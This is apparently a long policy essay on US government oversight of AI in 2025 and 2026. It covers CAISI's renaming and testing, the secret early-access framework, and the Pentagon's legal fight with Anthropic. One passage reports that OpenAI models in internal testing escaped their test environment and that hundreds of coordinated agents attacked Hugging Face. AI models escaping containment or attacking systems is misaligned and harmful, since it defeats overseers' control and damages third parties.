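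It is unclear what that something is. A Facebook employee who deletes a post does not violate the First Amendment, and under *Moody* the platform's choice is protected expression. Yet an officer could reasonably read the cable as covering anyone who helped a private company remove a lawful post, and removing lawful posts is a large part of what moderators do. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, calls the policy unconstitutional in *New Trump Administration Visa Vetting Policy Targeting Online Trust and Safety Workers* (2025).

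Shortly before Christmas the State Department imposed visa restrictions on Breton and several leaders of civil society groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called them "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex", according to *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (Kaye, 2026). Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger had brought the phrase "censorship-industrial complex" to Congress in 2023 to criticise American officials and academics, and Rubio was now using it to justify keeping foreigners out of the country. EDRi's *US pressure on the Digital Services Act in the Netherlands* reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France called the measures "coercion".

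Kaye, a law professor and former United Nations expert on free expression, replies that there is no censorship and no complex. That claim is too sweeping, given Breton's letter to Musk. But Breton had been an official with power over X, whereas the campaigners could only publish research and lobby. The First Amendment protects such advocacy by Americans. Punishing people for the opinions they advocate is hard to reconcile with a policy meant to defend free speech.

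Reuters's list of work areas does not name AI safety, but it includes "online safety" and "compliance", which describe many jobs at AI companies. An engineer from India who had trained a chatbot to refuse requests like those made to Grok might have to explain that work to a consular officer. The work should not count against her under the cable's terms, because sexual abuse images of children are not protected expression. A colleague who had worked on hateful content or election misinformation would be at greater risk of being refused a visa.

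The policy could affect AI companies even if officers rarely deny visas. Foreign staff who expect visa problems may avoid safety jobs or describe them vaguely on LinkedIn. Some companies have few safety staff to lose. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

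## The US AI Safety Institute after its renaming, and secret testing of new models

While the State Department screened foreigners for past safety work at technology companies, the US government employed a small safety staff at the former AI Safety Institute within NIST. In 2025 the Trump administration changed the institute's name and vocabulary but let it keep testing models. In 2026 the White House gave other agencies the lead in judging the most capable American models and kept the rules for doing so secret.

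### The institute's work under Biden

In its first year the institute drafted guidance for developers, set up a research consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits, and began testing models. By the end of 2024 it had published two pre-release evaluations with its British counterpart, one of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. The testers measured what the models could do in biology, hacking and software engineering. They also tried to trick Claude, but not o1, into answering requests it should refuse. They did not score either model's political opinions.

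These tests give little support to House Republicans' warning in December 2024 that the institute could become a gatekeeper for speech. In its paperwork, the consortium invited members to work on discriminatory behaviour in models and on labels for synthetic content, and this is better evidence for the Republicans' complaint.

### Changes of name and vocabulary in 2025

Trump's officials first changed the research agreement for members of the institute's consortium. *Wired* reported that NIST sent members a new version in March 2025. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and now asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It had also removed earlier requests for work on discriminatory behaviour and on tracing where content came from.

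The old and new terms overlap more than the political dispute suggests. Researchers could use the same test to check whether a model marks down women's CVs, which would be studying fairness, or conservatives' CVs, which would be studying ideological bias.

Britain had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In 2023, the previous government had promised that the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change. The timing suggests that ministers were considering the Trump administration's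 views, though they did not give that as a reason.

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", a charge against the government, but he did not name any test or publication that had censored anybody. In the same statement he told CAISI to concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, which the institute had mostly been doing already. The one new task he added was to look for foreign influence in rival countries' models.

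| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Safety" gone from the name; "ideological bias" in, "AI fairness" out | "Safety" replaced by "security"; bias and free speech outside the remit |
| Staff | First director left in February 2025; another reportedly lasted four days in 2026 | New team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office |
| Budget | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024; no change made by the renaming itself | £100 million at the start in 2023; no cut announced with the renaming |
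| Tests | Cyber and weapons tests continued; tests of Chinese models' politics added | Cyber and weapons tests continued, some of them with CAISI |

The staff changes are hard to connect to the censorship charge. In February 2025 the press reported that planned dismissals of recent hires at NIST could gut the institute, which was barely a year old. A year later the administration appointed Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, to run CAISI. He was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), and Chris Fall replaced him. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which may have counted against Burns, but Axios gives no reason for his removal.

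### CAISI's tests for Communist Party narratives

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. CAISI published its first results that September, in an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model on a set of "politically sensitive questions", according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI asked the questions in English and Chinese and counted the answers that repeated party narratives it considered inaccurate or misleading.

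NIST (2025) reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The underlying rates were fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The ratio sounds dramatic partly because the American models hardly ever repeated them.

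CAISI later gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a "CCP alignment score" of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5 and other models. An American who tried Kimi only in English would therefore see much less of the problem than a Chinese speaker. The score can also understate censorship, because a model that changes the subject when asked about the Tiananmen Square massacre has not repeated a CCP narrative.

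Other researchers have found a similar slant, so there is little reason to think CAISI invented it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, which developers had built from the first, said the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in such camps. However, Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who build on Chinese models struggle to remove the party's guidance. The two findings can both be true, since the result may depend on how a developer adapts the model and which questions the testers ask.

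Still, CAISI is a government agency that measured the political content of AI, which is what free-speech critics had feared from the institute under Biden. Someone in the government had to decide which narratives were false and which were merely "misleading", a word that can cover true statements. Such a judgment is easy to defend when the question is whether the camps exist, but it would be harder to defend when the question is who provoked a trade war, because American officials have their own position on that.

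But measuring speech does not suppress it. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court let the government keep classifying three Canadian films as "political propaganda" because the label did not stop anyone from showing or watching them. CAISI's reports did not ban DeepSeek either. A constitutional violation would be more likely if an agency scored American models the same way and officials then used the scores against the developers.

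CAISI appears to have moved away from such tests in its more recent reports. NIST lists nine benchmarks for CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and none concerns politics.

### The order of June 2026 and the halt to public reports

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to reflect the Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions. Within days the details disappeared from the department's website. Reuters could not establish why, according to its report carried by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

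Later in May, Trump postponed an executive order on testing hours before he was due to sign it. The draft would have given agencies 90 days with each new model, according to CyberScoop. He signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text. Under section 3:

- agencies develop a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations;
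- the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models";
- developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners";
- the government helps to choose those partners, who get the model before the public does.

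Trump added that nothing in the section authorised a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

He gave joint responsibility for the tests to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency that Republicans had accused of censorship for years. According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, the administration had by then cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. The order does not name CAISI, but it gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, a consulting role through the commerce secretary.

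On 9 June Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. The officials worried that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models and share results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman did not deny the report to the *Journal* and called the work a "whole-of-government effort". Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the *Journal*'s report.

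Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, citing the *Journal* article (Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses off unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's part in the work but asked that CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

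CAISI was publishing again within six weeks of the reported order, at least about Chinese models. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2 and reported that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. Six days later, NIST released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced with the British institute. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

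Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, describes the American models in that comparison only as "top, unnamed US models". In April, CAISI had published scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 alongside DeepSeek's. Officials may not have wanted to reveal which American model is best at breaking into computers. As a result, the public can read the government's warnings about Chinese models but not its findings about the American models that most Americans use.

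### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market. The directive came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended access to both models worldwide. Officials had never before used that export-control power to restrict access to an AI model.

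Little has been made public about the reason. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised concerns with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about safety issues at Anthropic. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security. Mythos 5 came back first, for a group of "trusted partners" whom the government did not identify. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July.

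OpenAI avoided a public order. In late June, it agreed to a government request to limit its newest models to partners that officials had vetted, and it released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a model built for cybersecurity.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for early access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," the official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only participants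 would see the details, according to Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It said it wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the scheme's legal authority, but not the classified tests. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the June order had created for finding and repairing software flaws with AI.

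In the complaint, Protect Democracy contrasts the government's secrecy with the response to an accident that July, when OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. By the end of August, OpenAI and outside evaluators had published detailed accounts, but the evaluators could not tell whether the government's framework tests for this kind of failure.

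On 9 September, 28 groups wrote to Trump in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. The groups accepted that officials might have to withhold parts of the framework for security. But they objected that early access carries the power "to deny or restrict access for the general public", and that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage small and open-source developers.

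Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the administration had generally left smaller developers out of its conversations. That exclusion resembles the concentration of power Greg Lukianoff warned the House about in 2024. He was concerned about Biden's policy, but his argument applies equally to a secret framework under Trump.

The lawsuit has produced very little information. Kratsios's office handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*) found almost everything redacted except the names of two officials. The two sides then reached an agreement about producing the key documents, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

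An index that came with the refusal gives the clearest public outline so far. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a little-known news site, summarises it:

| Records withheld | What the index describes |
|---|---|
| One, seven pages | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 |
| One, seven pages | A draft executive order of 24 May, which the government cites on legal authority |
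| 28, totalling 46 pages | Messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before release |

The second entry shows that when asked for the legal basis of the framework, the government cited a confidential draft order rather than a law passed by Congress. By early November the government was still refusing to publish the framework, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on whether the government may withhold it.

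### The September accord and its outside auditors

The administration has been more open about a second set of promises, the voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

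Outside auditors could reduce the government's role, since officials would not have to examine models themselves. How far they would reduce it depends on who writes the standards and whether those standards cover only security. An auditor can check whether a company is able to keep a model inside its test environment without reading the model's answers on immigration, but would have to read them to apply a standard on "ideological bias."

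Five of the six companies had also signed Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, and Jim Jordan later wrote to all five about government pressure. By the same standard, he should write to the companies about the accord too.

### The security case for secrecy

The administration's case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to do well or badly on them, and a published list of the attacks each model can perform would help criminals choose which model to misuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that Trump's order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The break-in at Hugging Face made the concern about attacks much less hypothetical.

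There is also a reasonable case for withholding the partners' names. According to the government, the names come from confidential customer lists that AI companies submitted for national security purposes. A list of the banks and utilities with early access to a powerful hacking tool would be useful to anyone hoping to steal it.

The case for keeping the whole framework secret is much weaker. Trump's order classified the tests but not the framework, and in August the White House official described the framework as unclassified. But in October the government claimed an exemption for national security secrets, which applies only to properly classified information. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but a judge may ask what had changed since they discussed it with a group of companies.

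The government also claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage" and that it cannot separate out any part for release. That is hard to believe of all seven pages. The order says the framework should cover subjects such as confidentiality rules, protection of companies' intellectual property and how a developer asks whether its model qualifies, and an enemy would learn little from most of that. Chris McGuire, who works on national security and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote on X that the country cannot regulate AI with "secret, voluntary rules".

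### Whether "voluntary" testing has become coercive

House Republicans argued in 2024 that voluntary testing was coercive, but they had no example of a threat. The events of June 2026 gave much better evidence that the government can pressure developers and will do so quickly. A developer deciding whether to share its next model now knows that officials can have a product withdrawn worldwide in ninety minutes.

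The companies seem to have understood their position even earlier. Sources at leading developers told Axios in May that they were cooperating with the White House, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) says the companies saw a need to do so "to avoid more draconian steps". According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, participation will probably be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that stay out risk national security scrutiny. An October analysis in *Lawfare* calls the overall result a licensing system in practice. The 28 messages in the index support that description, because a company that must wait to hear which customers may have its product is in effect asking permission.

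The government issued its directive to Anthropic over security concerns about two models, and it relented after Anthropic worked on them. On the available evidence, it was not punishing Anthropic for refusing a test, since Anthropic had let the institute test its models since 2024 and had just renewed the agreement. OpenAI's concession two weeks later looks more like the pattern House Republicans described, because it followed a request from a government that had just shown it could act against a developer. But OpenAI may also have agreed that a gradual release was sensible.

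Pressure to submit to testing is not censorship by itself, either. *Vullo* concerns threats meant to punish or suppress speech, whereas the June order concerns cyber capabilities. Officials have objected to chatbots' political answers, as Missouri's attorney general did in 2025, but there is no public sign that anyone has done so through the federal testing process. A developer could still argue that withdrawing a whole model suppresses a vast amount of lawful expression along with the dangerous kind. The government would answer that it was controlling a technology, as it does with advanced chips, and no court has settled the question.

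The House staff were therefore largely right about how voluntary schemes can become less voluntary, but this happened under an administration that shared their views on censorship. The change does not show that the August 2024 agreements were coercive. The institute could not hold back a model under those agreements, and it published its findings.

### Political influence on American models

Critics of the framework worry most about favouritism. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of playing companies off against each other and retaliating against AI developers that limit how their technology is used. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret rules known to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

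Solid evidence supports the charge of retaliation. In August 2026 a federal judge found the government's measures against Anthropic, including its designation as a supply-chain risk, "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). That dispute was about military uses of Claude, not its political answers, but it gives other developers a reason to avoid displeasing officials.

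There is no evidence that anyone has used testing to change a model's politics, but it could happen without an order. An official reviewing a model for hacking skills might mention that its answers about the president seemed unfair, and the developer, with a release date a few weeks away, might adjust them. The administration has stated its preferences on ideological bias often enough for companies to guess what would please it. CAISI has also already tested DeepSeek with a set of political questions, and it could just as easily test American models with a different set.

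The limits in the June order offer some protection, because an official who raised a chatbot's opinions during a cyber review would be going beyond the order. But outsiders cannot check whether the framework keeps to those limits. The developers who have read it are best placed to report such a remark, but they would have strong reasons to keep quiet because they depend on the government's goodwill for their next release.

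## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. Although the dispute was about what a customer may do with a model, officials described it in the same terms of ideological bias that Missouri's attorney general and the FTC had used to object to what chatbots tell people.

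### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its policy by technical means. The Pentagon seemed content with this arrangement. While the limits applied, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

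That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people and use a model to assemble them into profiles, a task too large for any staff of human analysts. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

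Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

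Trump's post followed the next afternoon. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering the designation, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this meant that a firm that sold boots to the army could not use Claude for its payroll. According to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

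### How "woke" came to describe AI safety

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had used the word "woke" against Anthropic months earlier. In October 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fears of advanced AI. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated dangers to win rules that would burden smaller rivals. Days later he accused the company of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" through laws in Democratic states such as California.

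Sacks and Anthropic did disagree about who should regulate AI. Sacks wanted to stop states from passing their own rules, while Amodei had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic had also endorsed California's SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In his reply to the attacks, Amodei said he would prefer a national standard and that SB 53 exempted smaller companies. On political bias, he cited the Manhattan Institute's report, which had found Claude less slanted than most of its rivals.

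The charge of regulatory capture deserves an answer because it resembles Greg Lukianoff's argument against heavy regulation. The exemption for smaller companies partly answers it, although a start-up that succeeds will eventually lose the exemption. Calling the policy "woke" adds nothing to the argument, because a duty to report a dangerous failure has nothing to do with race or sex. The word does have some connection to Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems.

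In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. In the same passage he also rejected models with ideological "tuning", and so presented limits on use and political slant as the same kind of fault. In his post of 27 February, he condemned the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members worry about catastrophes caused by AI.

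A model with a political slant may give an intelligence analyst a distorted answer, which is the problem Trump's order on "woke AI" addresses. A contractual ban on autonomous weapons is different because it doesn't change the model's answers. Michael warned in a memo that Claude might contain "hidden biases", but the government's record included no examples.

The part of the dispute that most resembled content moderation involved the CDC, which had been using the commercial version of Claude. In 2025 the model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Government lawyers cited the episode repeatedly, but the record contained no evidence that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious or was unhappy with the fix.

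### The government's case

Insults aside, Hegseth's position has considerable merit. A customer may refuse a supplier's terms, and the Pentagon had other suppliers that had never asked for such limits. The president and Congress, who decide how the country fights and whom it may watch, are elected, and Amodei is not. If every software company added its own conditions, a commander would have to know several firms' ethics policies as well as the law. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit, an arrangement no military would want to depend on during an attack.

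The Pentagon also had a reason to worry about the company's future conduct. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked the conversation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but an officer could reasonably wonder whether it would object to the next one. Inspecting the model would not settle the question. Justice Department lawyers told a judge in July that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware.

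Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a vendor creates uncertainty in military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on.

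These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but they do not explain why the Treasury and the boot supplier had to stop using Claude.

### Judge Lin's two rulings

On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the first designation. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not seek an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled in the parallel case.

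Lin issued her final ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August, in 59 pages. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that:

1. it had engaged in activity that the Constitution protects;
2. the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing;
3. the protected activity was a substantial motive for that response.

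The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without any wish to retaliate, not just that it could lawfully have done so.

Government lawyers argued that the case involved a contract negotiation and no protected speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had spoken publicly about how the government should use AI. She cited *Vullo* to support the point that officials can suppress speech by attacking a speaker's business relationships. The lawyers did not contest the second part of the test. Thirty-eight people who work on AI had told the court that the measures were discouraging professional debate about AI's risks.

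To determine the motive, Lin relied on the two posts and on Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation. She took "strong-arm", which Trump and Hegseth both used, to mean public pressure, but Trump complained in the same sentence that Anthropic wanted the military to obey its terms of service, which sounds like an objection to the contract. The memo is much better evidence, since Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

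The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. But the limits had been in force for two years, and Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk from before the negotiations became public. Some of the government's actions were also hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." By April, White House officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos.

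The government's technical argument had also weakened. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then relied on the possibility that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to install it.

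Lin also found that officials had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that the law used for the first designation targets covert sabotage by an adversary. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She treated the officials' talk of ideology as evidence of retaliation but did not decide Anthropic's separate claim of viewpoint discrimination, so she did not rule on whether the government may penalise a company for being "woke".

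Lin rejected the use of a security label and a government-wide ban to punish Anthropic for making its disagreement with the Pentagon public. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose another AI vendor and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, and her ruling does not require it to accept either of Anthropic's limits. She also did not say that a company should decide how the military uses AI. Amodei himself had written that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

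### The D.C. Circuit's opposite answer

Hegseth based his second designation on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, can review such decisions, and in April its judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during an active military conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures against it could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

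On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
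| Reason for the Pentagon's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but that the 2018 law concerns what a supplier does, not why. He accepted that Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely. But the Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one's behaviour in training. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also feared "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause important operations to fail. The ruling favours the government more than Lin's did, because it lets the Pentagon treat an openly stated limit as a security risk.

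The two courts could differ on the wording of the statutes without contradicting each other, and Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Their disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. The timing supports him, since Anthropic had campaigned for regulation for years without penalty. But Lin had based her finding mainly on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand rather than its support for regulation, and Michael had named that criticism in his memo.

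In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson noted that "manipulate" appears in the 2018 law beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate deception. Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) also argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words indicate a narrower purpose.

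Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The company says in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

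By the start of December 2026, Anthropic had won back the right to sell to civilian agencies and to do ordinary business with defence contractors. The Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems, even though the government had considered Anthropic's models important enough to restrict under export controls in June.

The D.C. Circuit's decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. But silence might not protect them, because on Katsas's reasoning the Pentagon could have excluded Anthropic for keeping its two limits even if Amodei had never mentioned them in public.

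## How exposed AI safety institutions are to the same attack, and what might protect them

Anthropic could afford to fight the Pentagon in two courts at once, but most organisations that test AI models for serious dangers are much smaller. If they were accused of censorship, they would be in roughly the same position as the misinformation researchers whose federal grants the Trump administration cancelled in 2025. How badly the accusation would hurt them depends on how many of those researchers' weaknesses they share.

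### What made misinformation research easy to attack

The most damaging weakness was a direct channel to companies about lawful speech. The Senate Commerce Committee found that CISA forwarded reports of false posts about voting to the platforms, and that by the 2022 election it had handed this work to nonprofit partners because it lacked the capacity. The committee asked eight companies whether they had checked CISA's legal authority before dealing with it on moderation. Three did not reply, and according to the committee, none of the other five had checked. Both sides agree that the channel existed but dispute how much pressure it put on companies.

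Researchers also had to decide what was false while the facts were still in dispute. Besides the origin of COVID-19, the committee cites the contents of Hunter Biden's laptop, which many people dismissed as fake in 2020 and the Justice Department later presented in court as authentic. Critics choose examples that support their case, though, and some posts are indisputably false, such as one that gives the wrong date for an election. The committee also relies on the field's research when the findings suit it, citing a 2023 New York University study as proof that Russian activity on Twitter played no meaningful role in Trump's 2016 victory.

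The most contested part of the case is the critics' view that the researchers and their donors were partisan. The critics inferred the researchers' politics mostly from whose posts were flagged. A biased analyst could flag one side more often, but so would a fair analyst if that side posted more false claims.

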